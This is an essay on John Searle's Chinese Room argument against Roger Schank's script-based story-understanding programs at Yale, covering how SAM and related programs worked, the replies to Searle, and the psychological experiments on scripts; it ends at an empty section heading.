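# John Searle's Chinese Room argument against Roger Schank's story-understanding programs

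## How Schank's programs answered questions about stories

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) used the Chinese Room thought experiment to argue that a computer can never understand language just by running a program. His example was a family of programs from Yale University, where Roger Schank (1946–2023) and his students had spent much of the 1970s getting computers to read short stories and answer questions about them. Schank replied in the same journal issue and later became a harsh critic of claims that machines understand.

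Schank moved from Stanford to Yale in 1974 to work on models of human memory with Robert Abelson, a social psychologist. Their student Richard Cullingford illustrated the problem they were working on with a story in *An Approach to the Organization of Mundane World Knowledge* (1975). A hostess seats John in a restaurant and gives him a menu. He orders a lobster, is served quickly, leaves a large tip and goes. The story doesn't say whether John ate the lobster or paid for it, but hardly any reader would hesitate to say he did both. A computer couldn't infer this from grammar alone. Schank and Abelson thought that readers infer it from their knowledge of how restaurants work, and that a program would need the same knowledge in a form it could search.

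### Conceptual dependency

Schank's notation for the meaning of sentences, conceptual dependency, dates from 1969, before the move to Yale. It replaces the verbs of a language with a small set of basic acts. PTRANS is a change in something's physical location. ATRANS is a transfer of an abstract relationship such as possession, MTRANS a transfer of information, and INGEST the taking of something into the body. Each act has slots for who does it, to what, from where and to where. "John gave Mary a book" comes out roughly like this:

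```
ACTOR   John
ACT     ATRANS (possession)
OBJECT  book
FROM    John
TO      Mary
```

"Mary got a book from John" comes out the same way, since the notation is meant to be independent of the words.

The notation lets a programmer write one rule of inference where English would seem to need many. *Skimming Stories in Real Time*, Gerald DeJong's 1979 Yale doctoral thesis, compares a man who throws a knife at someone with a man who takes aim and lets the knife fly. One rule, that a moving object may hit what it is moving towards, covers both. SAM (Script Applier Mechanism), the best known of the Yale programs, used the notation similarly to recognise events. Its pattern for a person doing a PTRANS of himself to the inside of a restaurant matched both "John walked into Leone's" and "John came into Leone's from the subway". The match left out the walking and the subway, which Cullingford called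 "a crude beginning for a theory of forgetting".

The notation does not specify which inferences to draw, and far too many are possible. An earlier program by Charles Rieger drew as many as it could from each sentence and looked for two chains of inferences that met. DeJong pointed out that if a sentence described someone throwing a knife, such a program could infer that the thrower no longer has the knife, that throwing takes energy, that the thrower is therefore tired, and that he will go to sleep. If the next sentence mentions blood on the floor, none of these inferences helps to explain it.

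### Scripts

A script gets round the difficulty by storing the useful inferences in advance. It is a description of a routine situation, such as eating in a restaurant, with its roles, its objects and the expected order of events. Schank, in *Using Knowledge to Understand*, a workshop paper of 1975, wrote out a restaurant script from the customer's point of view. Slightly shortened, it goes:

| Scene | Acts in order |
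|---|---|
| Entering | PTRANS: customer goes in; PTRANS: walks to a table; MOVE: sits |
| Ordering | ATRANS: gets a menu; MBUILD: chooses; MTRANS: tells the waitress |
| Eating | ATRANS: gets the food; INGEST: eats it |
| Exiting | MTRANS: asks for the check; ATRANS: tips; ATRANS: pays the cashier; PTRANS: leaves |

MOVE means moving a body part, and MBUILD means forming a thought. Each act makes the next one possible, so the script is a causal chain. It can also branch. In a cafeteria, for example, the customer picks up the food instead of ordering it. Schank considered eating and paying essential to a restaurant visit, and every ordinary path through the script included them.

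Schank and Abelson's 1977 book, *Scripts, Plans, Goals and Understanding*, contains the version of the restaurant script that people usually reproduce. It keeps the four scenes and the roles, and adds props (tables, a menu, food, a check, money), entry conditions (the customer is hungry and has money) and results (the customer has less money and is no longer hungry, and the owner has more money).

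SAM used a script's entry conditions to connect events in a story. In the longest story that Cullingford reported, a thief picks John's pocket on the subway, and John then eats lasagna at Leone's, finds that he cannot pay, and has to wash dishes. Having money is an entry condition of the restaurant script, so SAM checked the earlier events when John could not pay, found the theft, and did not mark the empty pocket as a strange event that needed its own explanation.

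A program also has to pick the right script. Schank gave each script "headers", which are words and circumstances that call it up. The word "restaurant" is a header for the restaurant script, but only in the context of someone getting a meal. A story about a fuel oil delivery to a restaurant should not call up the script.

### The burnt hamburger

Searle explained the Yale programs with a pair of stories. In the first, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burnt to a crisp, and he storms out without paying or tipping. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, people say no. A script program would reach the same answer roughly as follows.

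The parser turns the opening sentence into two acts, a PTRANS of the man into a restaurant and an MTRANS of an order for a hamburger. The PTRANS calls up the restaurant script and puts the man in the customer's role, and the MTRANS matches a line in the ordering scene. The script has steps between these two acts that are missing from the story (finding a table, sitting down, looking at a menu), and the program copies them into its record of the story. It also fills in a waitress as the person who took the order.

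After the food arrives, the next act in the script is INGEST, but in the text the hamburger is ruined and the angry customer leaves (a PTRANS) without paying. Cullingford called an event that blocks the normal course of a script an "interference", and a path that leaves the script early an "abort" path. The program follows an abort path from the arrival of the food to the customer's exit. Eating is not on that path, so the program does not record an INGEST.

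The same parser converts the question into an INGEST with the man as actor and the hamburger as object. The program searches the record, finds no such act, finds that the visit broke off before the meal, and prints "no". In Searle's second story, the man is very pleased with the hamburger, leaves a large tip and pays. Those events lie on the normal path, so the program fills in the INGEST that comes before them and answers "yes". Neither story mentions eating. The answers differ because the program took different paths through the script, both of which a programmer had written beforehand.

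### What SAM could actually do

That trace is a simplification. The closest of Cullingford's published runs uses a story of four short sentences, in which John goes to a restaurant, sits down, gets mad and leaves. SAM's paraphrase added that a waiter did not come to the table and that this upset John. The inference is sensible, but John might have been angry about the prices or a phone call. SAM added this explanation because its script had an abort path in which the waiter neglects the customer.

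The restaurant script would need a separate path for a burnt hamburger. Schank's paper describes a milder case, in which John finds his hamburger tasteless and asks the waitress to yell at the chef. Schank noted that the complaint fits nowhere in the restaurant script and assigned it to a separate script for complaining. A customer who walks out without paying is even harder for such a program to handle. Once SAM had processed an order, it was ready for sentences about cooking, serving, eating or paying, but not about leaving, because the customer had not yet paid.

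SAM did well on the lobster story. It summarised the visit as John going to a restaurant and eating a lobster. When asked whether John paid the bill, it answered that he had paid the check. When asked whether the waiter gave John a menu, it corrected the question, as a helpful person would, by replying that John got the menu from the hostess. When asked about the large tip, it answered, "Probably John remembered the waiter served a lobster to him quickly." It also paraphrased the story at length in Chinese, five years before Searle chose that language for his thought experiment.

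The 1975 version of SAM had only three ordinary scripts, for buses, subways and restaurants, and all of them assumed a single main character. It could not yet recognise "the restaurant" as a second mention of Leone's. It recorded a story as a single line of events, so it could not handle a cook making lasagna while a wine steward poured the wine. It took about eight minutes to process the nine-sentence pickpocket story on a computer with no other users. DeJong, who worked in the same laboratory a few years later, added that SAM had to account for every event in its input, so it failed completely on a story that departed from the script in an unforeseen way.

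### Stories that no script covers

Some stories are not about routine events. In Schank's example, a man wants to become chief supervisor at his plant and decides to go and get some arsenic. Readers see at once what he has in mind, but they surely have no script for poisoning someone to get a promotion. Schank proposed that they also use a second kind of knowledge, about goals and the general means of reaching them, which he called plans. He thought the plan for gaining power was too complicated to start with, so he worked out the idea for a hungry bear in a forest. To eat, the bear must get food, which involves finding it, going to it and taking it. If somebody else controls the food, the bear can ask for it, give a reason, bargain, threaten, steal or use force, and each of these has its own preconditions. The same few methods would serve many goals, and Schank expected the full list of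 both to be very small.

Robert Wilensky built this approach into PAM (Plan Applier Mechanism). DeJong described how a program like it would handle a story in which John has a copy of *Crime and Punishment* and Bill wants the book very much. The program would predict from Bill's goal that he will try to get the book. If the next sentence is "He took it", the program can use that prediction to interpret the sentence as saying that Bill took the book. In other stories, "He took it" could mean that someone swallowed medicine, captured a bishop in chess or accepted advice.

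DeJong's program FRUMP (Fast Reading Understanding and Memory Program) skimmed live news from the United Press International wire. It used "sketchy scripts" that held only the few important events of, for example, an earthquake or a kidnapping, and it ignored everything else. This made it much faster than SAM and able to process stories that nobody at Yale had seen, but it also led to a kind of mistake that SAM was less likely to make. In March 1979 the wire carried a report of a bomb that had gone off in Jerusalem at about the time Egypt and Israel were signing their peace treaty in Washington. FRUMP had a script for agreements but none for bombings, and it printed "Egypt and Israel have agreed to a treaty." The sentence is true, but a person who read only the summary would not know that the story was about a bomb. After the programmers added a script for explosions and several words, FRUMP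 summarised the story correctly.

DeJong published the results of a full day's run, which most builders of such programs did not do at the time. On April 5, 1979, the wire carried 368 items. By his count, 100 were not news articles and another 147 described nothing routine enough for a script. Of the remaining 121, FRUMP had the right script for 29. It processed 11 of those correctly and passed over 13 entirely. DeJong considered this a poor day and said FRUMP usually processed about a tenth of everything on the wire correctly. By his other figures, that is roughly two thirds of the stories for which it had a script. Schank (1991) later recalled a similar figure, 75 percent, in *Where's the AI?*, where he judged SAM much less favorably.

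Most of the day's errors came from missing words and missing scripts. DeJong held that such gaps did not count against the design, though in his preface he complains about researchers who build a toy system and then claim that a real one only needs more vocabulary and more knowledge of the world. He did not claim that more scripts would be enough for everything. Scripts could not handle editorials, because a good argument is usually new. Nor could they handle a human-interest piece about a Mr. Zzyzzx, last in the Madison telephone book, who met young women through the prank calls he got.

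### "Story understander"

The Yale group used the word "understand" freely. A 1975 report by Schank and his laboratory was titled "SAM—A Story Understander". Schank and Abelson (1975) wrote in *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* that SAM "is capable of using scripts to understand". The title of Abelson (1975), *Does a Story Understander Need a Point of View?*, uses "story understander" as the ordinary name for a type of program.

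Researchers occasionally put the word "understand" in quotation marks, as Cullingford did once when describing SAM's internal processing and DeJong did repeatedly. DeJong also defined the term, which was rarer. For him, understanding a text meant creating an unambiguous representation of it that was free of the text's own words and included the events and causes the text implies without stating. By this standard, a program understands the burnt hamburger story once it builds the correct record, which contains no INGEST, even if nothing in the machine has an idea of what a hamburger is. Schank's 1975 account was looser. He described understanding as fitting new information into an organised view of the world, and wrote about what it would take to build "a real understanding system", which leaves it unclear whether he thought SAM already was one.

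The group also made claims about people. Cullingford wrote that SAM as a whole was "intended to model human understanding of simple, script-like stories", and Schank held that children acquire scripts by going through the same situations repeatedly. A reader of these papers in the late 1970s could fairly conclude that the programs understood stories and that they showed how people do it. Searle attacked both conclusions, using "understand" in the sense in which an English speaker understands English.

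## Searle's case that the programs understand nothing

### The visit to Yale

In 1987, Searle told Krajewski in *Interview with John Searle* how he came up with the argument. He had to give some lectures at Yale, knew nothing about the work there, and bought a book to read on the plane to New Haven. He thought of the Chinese Room on the flight, "between cocktails and dinner". He did not name the book, but it was probably Schank and Abelson's *Scripts, Plans, Goals and Understanding*, the only work of Schank's that he cites in his article.

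Schank wrote in 2016 that Searle had spent a week in his laboratory and had talked more with the students than with him. He guessed that this was why Searle thought he believed in strong AI, which Schank denied.

The two accounts are compatible. If both are accurate, Searle had already thought of the argument when he arrived and could try it out on the people who built the programs. In his article, he answers six objections and lists where he encountered each one, labeling two of them "Yale". He also thanked Schank and Wilensky, among others, for trying to overcome his ignorance of AI.

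In 1979, Searle's paper reached *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, a journal that prints articles with comments from other researchers. Harnad, the journal's editor at the time, recalled in *Minds, Machines and Searle 2* (2001) that he was not especially impressed and took the paper for one more tedious objection to the idea that people are computers. The paper became the most influential article of its kind that the journal had published.

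### Strong AI and weak AI

Searle began by separating two views of the computer's role in studying the mind. Weak AI, to which he had no objection, is the view that computers are useful tools because writing a hypothesis as a program forces researchers to make it precise and lets them test it. Strong AI is the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands, and that its program explains human understanding.

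Strong AI holds that the machine literally understands a hamburger story when it answers that the man did not eat the hamburger. It also holds that the machine and its program explain how people understand the story and answer the question. Searle considered both claims "totally unsupported" by Schank's work, though he added in a footnote that he was not saying Schank himself was committed to either.

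The footnote raises the question of who did hold these views. Searle named the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had written that the cognition they claimed for computers was exactly the same as human cognition. He also quoted another pioneer, John McCarthy, who had written that machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Harnad later complained that no one was quite ready to accept "strong AI" as their own position. But Schank had at least used the language of understanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he wrote in 1978 that SAM "understands stories about domains about which it has knowledge".

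### The room

Searle proposed testing any theory of the mind by asking what it would be like if one's own mind worked the way the theory says all minds do. So he imagined doing the Yale program's job himself, locked in a room. He knows no Chinese and is not even confident that he could tell Chinese writing from Japanese or from meaningless squiggles. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching the symbols in one batch with those in another. The rules identify the symbols only by their shapes, which is what Searle means by "formal" symbols.

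| What Searle has in the room | What the people outside call it | What it stands for in the Yale program |
|---|---|---|
| First batch of Chinese writing | "A script" | The stored description of a restaurant visit |
| Second batch | A "story" | The text about the burnt hamburger |
| Third batch | "Questions" | "Did the man eat the hamburger?" |
| Rules in English | "The program" | The procedures for matching, filling in and answering |
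| Symbols he hands back | "Answers" | "No" |

Searle does not work through an example, but the burnt hamburger story would go roughly like this. He compares the shapes in the story with those in the script and, following the rules, copies out certain lines of the script. When he reaches the shapes for the customer storming out, he follows the rules to a different set of lines. After matching the shapes in the question, he searches his copy for the shape that stands for eating. He doesn't find it, so he hands back the symbol for "no" without knowing that it means "no" or that anyone has asked him a question.

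Putting the story in Chinese makes it easier to see that the machine has only symbols to work with. Schank's notation has labels such as INGEST, and an English speaker who reads a printout naturally thinks of eating. But a programmer could replace INGEST with any other mark throughout the program, and the program would still work. Searle makes the same point with arithmetic. A computer will type "4" when asked for 2 plus 2, but it doesn't know that "4" means 4.

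The people outside also give Searle stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. He supposes that the programmers become so good at writing rules that his Chinese answers are as good as a native speaker's, which is very generous to the Yale programs. From outside, his answers in the two languages look equally good, but he understands only the English stories.

### The steps of the argument

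The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a short formal version of the argument. With one premise split in two, and applied to stories, it runs:

1. If strong AI is true, some program would give an understanding of Chinese stories to anything that ran it.
2. A man who knows no Chinese could run that program by hand.
3. He would still not understand the stories.
4. So running a program is not enough for understanding, and strong AI is false.

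Step 1 depends on the idea that the hardware makes no difference. Harnad regards this idea as the weak point of the view Searle was attacking. If all machines running the same program have the same mental states, one machine without understanding is enough to show that the program does not produce understanding. Answering that electronic circuits are the right kind of thing to run the program, and that a man with a rule book is the wrong kind, would mean giving up strong AI. Searle (2008) made the same point in *Twenty-one years in the Chinese Room*.

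Step 2 requires only that the man could do it in principle. A story that took SAM minutes might take a man with a pencil years. Some critics have stressed how slow he would be, but Searle's definition of strong AI does not mention speed, and Harnad dismisses the idea that a program starts to understand once it runs fast enough. The step also assumes that a program this good could exist, but a critic who denies that is no longer defending strong AI.

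Step 3 assumes that the man can tell whether he understands. Harnad thinks the argument depends completely on this assumption, and therefore on understanding being a conscious state, though Searle did not put it that way. If a person could understand Chinese without being aware of it, the man's own report would not show whether he understands. Harnad finds it hard to believe that someone could exchange letters for a lifetime without ever knowing what any of them are about, and still understand the language.

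Reaching step 4 requires assuming that if anything in the room understood Chinese, the man would. Defenders of the systems reply reject this assumption.

Searle also concluded that Schank's own computer "understands nothing of any stories". The four steps alone do not establish this. They are meant to show that a program is not enough for understanding, but a particular machine might have something else that produces it. Searle allowed for this in 2008, when he wrote that running a certain program on certain hardware might be sufficient to cause consciousness. He therefore also had to assume that the Yale machine had nothing else that produced understanding, which is easy to accept for a computer of the 1970s.

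### Any program, and no understanding at all

Searle wrote of "Schank's program" without naming it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* identifies it as SAM. Searle chose it because he knew it better than similar work and thought it a clear example. He said that his argument did not depend on the program's details and would also apply to Terry Winograd's language program SHRDLU, Joseph Weizenbaum's conversation program ELIZA, and any other computer simulation of human mental processes.

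Searle argued that the programs understand nothing because a person can follow any set of formal rules without knowing what the symbols mean. A script for burnt hamburgers would add pages to the rule book, and Wilensky's rules about goals and plans would add more, but the man in the room would still be matching shapes. Searle then supposed that, by some miracle, Chinese speakers turned out to run exactly Schank's program in their heads. He wrote that the same program could still run on a system of water pipes, and the pipes would not understand Chinese.

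So how well the Yale programs perform is not evidence for or against Searle's argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his 1991 book, the philosopher Andy Clark agreed with Searle that a computer running Schank's program knows nothing about restaurants, but he thought the program's design mattered. He blamed its reliance on rules applied to sentence-like symbols, and thought that networks modelled more closely on the brain might do better.

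Several people had told Searle that understanding comes in degrees, which would leave room for SAM to understand a little. He agreed that there are degrees, and wrote that he understood stories in English, less well in French, even less in German, and not at all in Chinese. But he put the computer with his car and his adding machine, which he said understand nothing. A beginner in German knows what some of the words mean, but the man in the room can give any number of correct answers without knowing what a single Chinese symbol means.

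People say that an automatic door "knows" when to open. Searle thought this metaphor was natural because we build such things for our own purposes. He thought it would not be worth discussing a claim that Schank's computers understood stories only as the door understands its photoelectric cell. His argument therefore does not apply to understanding as DeJong defined it, which is building the right kind of representation of a text. The man in the room could build that representation with his pencil. Searle would say that DeJong had defined something other than what an English speaker does when understanding an English story.

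### Intentionality and the brain

Searle says the man in the Chinese case lacks intentionality, the feature of mental states by which they are about something. When someone reads the story in English, their thoughts are about a man and a hamburger. The symbols in the computer are about hamburgers only because programmers and users take them that way. Searle borrowed terms from linguistics to say that the computer has syntax (rules for arranging symbols) but no semantics (meaning).

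He also argued that a belief is defined by its content and has no particular form. People can express the belief that it is raining in any number of sentences and languages. Schank's conceptual dependency gives sentences with the same meaning the same form, but on Searle's view this does not answer the objection, because that form is one more arrangement of marks and somebody still has to know what they stand for.

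Searle held that intentionality comes from the biology of the brain. He compared it to lactation and photosynthesis, which depend on particular chemical processes. A computer simulation of photosynthesis makes no sugar, and a simulation of a rainstorm gets nobody wet, so he saw no reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand. He called the brain's capacity to produce mental states its "causal powers" and argued that any machine that understood would need equivalent powers.

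Searle allowed that things other than brains could think. He wrote that people are machines of a kind, and that people think. He held that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours could think too, and that Martians might do so with different chemistry. Whether a given material has the right causal powers was for him an empirical question. He did not explain how the brain produces intentionality, so "causal powers" is little more than a name for whatever produces it. But the Chinese Room argument does not depend on that explanation, only on the claim that following formal rules is not enough for understanding.

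### Whether the program explains human understanding

Searle was more cautious about the claim that the programs explain human understanding. He thought the room showed that a program is not sufficient for understanding, because the man runs it and does not understand. That leaves open whether people run something like Schank's program as part of reading. Supporters of strong AI told him that understanding English was the same sort of symbol manipulation the man does with Chinese, or perhaps more of it. "I have not demonstrated that this claim is false," he wrote, though he found it incredible. He accepted as an empirical possibility that Schank's program was part of how humans understand, but said that nobody had given "the slightest reason" to believe it.

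Searle considered only one possible reason to think that the programs explain human understanding, which is that people can also be described as running programs and might be running the same ones, since they give the same answers. He was right that this is weak evidence, because very different processes can produce the same answers. But he did not discuss experiments on how people read and remember stories, the obvious place to look for better evidence. His objection to the explanation claim therefore amounts to a demand for evidence.

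McCarthy (1980) rejected part of the claim for a different reason. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, he wrote that a program that understands is no more a theory of understanding than a man who understands is. The program can only illustrate a theory, and the theory has to say more than that a certain program understands about restaurants. He was unsure whether this was a complaint about Searle or about some of the researchers Searle was criticising. The objection is compatible with believing, as McCarthy did, that a program might understand.

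### The systems reply

The best-known objection, called the systems reply, is that the whole system understands the story even though the man does not. The man is only one part of that system, which also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of Chinese symbols.

Searle answered by having the man memorize the rules and the symbols and do all the work in his head, so that he could even work outdoors. The whole system is now inside him. He still doesn't understand Chinese, so Searle concluded that the system doesn't either.

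Some defenders replied that the man now contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle said that the two were not even remotely alike. The English one knows that the stories are about restaurants and that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He thought the only reason to credit the Chinese subsystem with understanding was that it gave the right answers, and whether right answers are enough was the point in dispute. He added that a stomach also takes things in, processes them and puts things out, so by this standard it might have to count as understanding something.

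Searle labelled the systems reply "Berkeley", though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the reply to Yale. Robert Wilensky, who defended it in the same journal issue, took his doctorate at Yale in 1978 and joined the Berkeley faculty the same year, according to the University of California's *In Memoriam Robert Wilensky*. Academic Tree's *Robert Wilensky* lists him as a student of Schank's.

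Wilensky thought Searle's answer about memorizing contained a plain mistake. Searle had argued that the system could not understand if the man did not, because it was only a part of him. But capable systems often run on less capable ones. A computer's hardware may be unable to sort a list or multiply polynomials, though programs running on it can do both. A brain understands a good deal, even though each of its neurons probably understands little or nothing.

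Wilensky imagined handing the man a note that asks, in Chinese, whether the reader understands Chinese. By following the rules, the man writes back an indignant yes. Asked the same question in English, he says no. Wilensky argued that the two answers came from different systems and that Searle had confused the experiences of one with those of the other. He thought the mistake was tempting because the man has a complete human mind but uses only a small part of it to manipulate symbols. If a simple device did the same work, few people would think that its ignorance of Chinese settled whether the system understood the language. Searle replied that a written "yes" adds no evidence of understanding as long as the symbols have no meaning for the system that produces them.

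Wilensky was right that a system can have abilities that the thing running it lacks, even when the system is moved inside a man's head. But we judge sorting a list entirely by the result, and he and Searle disagreed about whether understanding is like that. Wilensky wrote that a simulation will have understanding if understanding is essentially a logical or symbolic activity, but not if it is a physical process like rain or digestion. He claimed only that the system remained a candidate for understanding.

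McCarthy took the same side. He called the man Mr. Hyde and the Chinese-speaking process in his head Dr. Jekyll, and argued that Jekyll could understand Chinese even though Hyde did not, provided Jekyll met certain other conditions for understanding. Harnad finds it far-fetched that memorizing meaningless symbols could create a second conscious mind, and he considers Searle's answer decisive, but he concedes that such possibilities keep the argument from being a proof.

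The systems reply is much less persuasive for the actual Yale programs than for the perfect program in the room. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by the philosopher David Cole, who asks what would happen if the people outside asked questions such as "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would not be Searle's, and they would begin to sound like those of another person. But Schank's programs answered only a few questions about other people in restaurants and similar settings, and had nothing to report about themselves.

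### The two replies from Yale

The people who gave Searle the robot reply wanted to put the computer inside a robot, with a television camera to let it see and arms and legs to let it act. They said such a robot would have genuine understanding, "unlike Schank's computer". So at least some of the people Searle talked to at Yale were ready to admit that the existing programs did not understand.

Searle pointed out that the reply also gives up the idea that thinking is only manipulating formal symbols, since it adds causal connections with the world. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands back move the robot's arms, but he doesn't know this. If the camera is pointing at a hamburger, he just gets more squiggles. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that a man sitting in the robot's head might be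 the wrong kind of connection between symbols and things, and that a different kind could still work. This is a fair objection to Searle's general conclusion, but it does not support the claim that SAM understood stories, because SAM's only contact with restaurants was through text that people had typed.

The other minds reply, also from Yale, is that Searle can tell whether other people understand only by their behaviour, so if a computer could pass the same tests, he ought to treat it the same way. Searle answered that he was asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. He argued that it could not be just a computational process and its output, because these can occur without understanding. His evidence was the room, so this answer fails if his answer to the systems reply does. The other minds reply also depends on the computer behaving as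 a person would. SAM did not, so anyone judging it by its behaviour had good reason to doubt that it understood.

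## Schank's reply in 1980 and Searle's answer

Schank's commentary in the same journal issue, *Understanding Searle*, is less than two pages long. He began by placing himself in the weak AI camp, "with a will to move to the strong side", and agreeing that his work supported neither of the two claims of strong AI. He wrote that "no program we have written can be said to truly understand yet", and that his programs therefore did not explain the human ability to understand.

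Two years earlier Schank had written that SAM understood stories about the domains it knew, so he had either changed his mind or begun to use "understand" more strictly. The first reason he gave was that the programs were incomplete, so they could only partially explain what people do. This reason does not rule out that a finished program could understand.

Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher, AI researchers at the University of Sussex, also admitted in the same issue that no existing program understood anything in the ordinary sense, because none was part of a larger system of beliefs and decisions. If someone tells the man in the room, in Chinese, that his house is on fire, he will process the symbols correctly but stay where he is.

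### The experiments on memory

Schank maintained that his programs helped to explain people. He took Searle to be saying that they never could, and called this "clearly quite wrong". Searle had complained only of a lack of evidence, and Schank offered some. He cited six pieces of research and wrote that all experimental work to date supported the script as an explanation of human abilities. According to the reference list published with Searle's article, the six were three journal papers, two conference talks and a Yale dissertation.

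*Scripts in Memory for Text* (Bower, Black and Turner, 1979), which reports seven experiments, was probably the most extensive of them. The researchers first checked whether people have the same scripts. They gave each of 161 Stanford students one of five situations and asked for a list of about 20 usual actions. The 33 students who wrote about restaurants produced 730 entries, and only four of these were mentioned by just one student. More than half of the students mentioned being seated, looking at the menu, ordering, eating, paying and leaving, which is close to what Schank had written down from his own knowledge. The instructions mattered, though, because when the researchers had earlier asked for a completely common, boring story, students wrote interesting stories about boring lectures.

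The main experiments tested whether readers fill in the steps that a story leaves out. In one, 45 students spent five minutes reading 18 very short stories, such as John's visit to a doctor. After half an hour of other work, they rated sentences from 1 (very sure they had not read it) to 7 (very sure they had). Some students read only the doctor story, while others also read about a visit to a dentist, or to a dentist and a chiropractor. The same arrangement applied to the other scripts. The average ratings were:

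| Sentence in the test | One story from the script | Two stories | Three stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in the story | 5.46 | 5.40 | 5.59 |
| Part of the script, but not stated | 3.91 | 4.62 | 4.81 |
| False, and not part of the script | 1.71 | 1.76 | 1.86 |

So the students were fairly inclined to believe they had read about John entering the doctor's office when the story had skipped it. In a similar experiment, 18 students wrote down what they remembered after 20 minutes. Script actions the stories had left out made up 19 percent of what they recalled when they had read one story from a script, and about 30 percent when they had read two or three.

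Scripts also affected how students remembered the order of events. Twelve students studied stories on cards and then tried to put the shuffled cards back in the order they had seen. Some stories had four of their twelve actions out of place, and the students moved these actions about halfway back towards their usual positions. In another experiment, 24 students recalled 53 percent of the events that interrupted a script, 38 percent of the routine actions and 32 percent of the irrelevant details.

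### What the experiments say about SAM

SAM also filled in the missing steps, but the false memories directly support the program only if readers fill them in the same way. Bower and colleagues compared two accounts of how readers might do this. In the "full copy" model, a reader makes a separate record of each story and writes the unstated steps into it while reading, which is essentially what SAM did. In the "partial copy" model, the reader records only the stated actions and marks the matching steps in the general script, which all stories of that type share. The reader works out the unstated steps later, if a question requires them.

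Reading the dentist story made students more likely to "remember" things that the doctor story had never mentioned. The partial copy model easily explains this confusion, because in that model both stories alter one shared script. If each story had its own complete record, there would be no obvious reason for one to affect memory of the other. The researchers therefore tentatively preferred the partial copy model, though they called it "regrettably complex". Their results were good evidence for scripts and some evidence against the way SAM used them.

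A test of reading speed gave less clear results. If each action in a script leads readers to expect the ones that follow, a sentence should take longer to read the further it is from the last action mentioned. In an experiment with 54 students, sentences took 2.60 seconds to read when they described the next step in the script, 2.73 seconds two steps on and 2.68 seconds three steps on. Bower and colleagues noted that the latest version of SAM apparently made predictions this way, favoring only the next step. Abelson had tried a similar test with the psychologist Lynne Reder and got one inconclusive and one mainly negative result. Schank's phrase "all experimental work" was therefore too strong, although the failed prediction was about reading speed and did not cast much doubt on scripts themselves.

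Bower and colleagues wrote that their results touched only a small part of script theory, and they listed problems the theory had not solved. One was explaining how people ever acquire a new script if they understand new situations by fitting them to scripts they already have. Another was accounting for people who do several things at once. SAM dealt with one script and one motive at a time, but two businessmen on a train might eat dinner, play chess and negotiate a contract, and one of them might lose the game on purpose to help the deal.

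Later experiments repeated the main finding. *Memory for scripts in young and older adults* cites several in which people recalled or recognized typical actions that they had never read about. It also points out that two theories could explain these results. One was the partial copy model. The other, from Schank and Abelson's 1977 book, held that memory keeps a pointer to the general script and a note of any departures from it. Psychologists soon largely agreed that people have this kind of knowledge, and argued instead about how memory organizes it.

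### Does this answer Searle?

Schank expected Searle to object that the experiments supported the theory of scripts but not the programs. He replied that the two could not be separated, because human understanding was too broad and detailed for a theory written in English, and only a working program could show whether a theory of it was even plausible.

This is partly right. Rieger's program made a great many useless inferences, a problem that is easy to miss until somebody builds the program. But Bower and colleagues tested scripts without running a program. They worked out what the description in Schank and Abelson's book implied about memory and gave stories to students. And if people have scripts but do not store stories as SAM did, then the theory can be right where the program is wrong, so the two are separable.

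The experiments supply some of the evidence Searle had asked for, that Schank's work described part of how people understand. They do not show that understanding consists in running such a program. The students could already read English and knew what a doctor was. Scripts help explain which unstated actions they added to the story, but not how the words came to mean anything to them. If someone wrote rules that made the man in the room mark certain missing lines of the script as already seen, his ratings of Chinese sentences could match the students' ratings of English ones, but he still wouldn't know that any of the sentences were about a doctor.

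Bower and colleagues raised a related point as a practical problem for psychologists, who have to judge from behavior which script, if any, a person is following. A guest can get through a formal state dinner by copying the people around him, without having the script for state dinners in his memory.

Schank suspected that Searle regarded psychology as irrelevant. Searle's argument doesn't require that, but his published answer to Schank, a single paragraph in a long response called *Intrinsic Intentionality*, does not mention the experiments. Schank had given up the first claim of strong AI, that the machine understands, and kept a reduced version of the second, that the program explains something about how people understand. Searle's answer did not refute this more modest claim. A program could help to explain human understanding without understanding anything itself, just as the simulated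 rainstorm in Searle's comparison gets nobody wet but may still help to explain storms.

### Life and empathy

Schank then turned to whether a machine could ever understand, first asking what life is. Biologists can describe the processes that go on in a living body and have stopped in a dead one that is physically intact, but he thought they still could not say what starts those processes. Understanding and consciousness seemed to him in the same position. We credit other people with them because we have them ourselves, which he called a rather unscientific basis.

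Schank gave "tentative no's" to the questions of whether a robot that functions as if it were alive would be alive, and whether a program that functions as if it understood would really understand. "I do not attribute beliefs to thermostats, car engines, or computers," he wrote, and he knew that this set him apart from most of his colleagues in AI. In the same issue, Marvin Minsky of MIT also compared the mind with life, but he argued that biology had succeeded by dropping the idea of being "alive" from its theories, and he expected a science of the mind to replace words like "believe" and "understand". Schank kept the ordinary word "understand" and denied that it applied to his programs, which put him closer to Searle than to Minsky.

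But Schank meant more by "understand" than Searle did. He said that his systems did not understand in the sense that means "true empathy of feeling and expression". That is a high standard, since a person can follow the story of the burnt hamburger without feeling anything for the customer. Searle's complaint was that the computer did not even know that "hamburger" meant hamburgers. A program without empathy might still understand in some lesser sense, and Searle meant his argument to rule that out as well.

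Schank called it an empirical question whether programs could ever reach the level of empathy. Searle grouped him with several commentators who, as he saw it, were hoping that newer and better programs would defeat the argument. Under the heading "Wait till next year", he replied that his objection applied to any program, however good. For Searle, the empirical question was which materials can do the work of a brain, not whether a program is enough by itself. His reply is fair to Schank's remark that his programs were unfinished, but less fair to the rest of the commentary, where Schank doubted that even a program that behaved as if it understood would really understand.

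### Who wrote the rules

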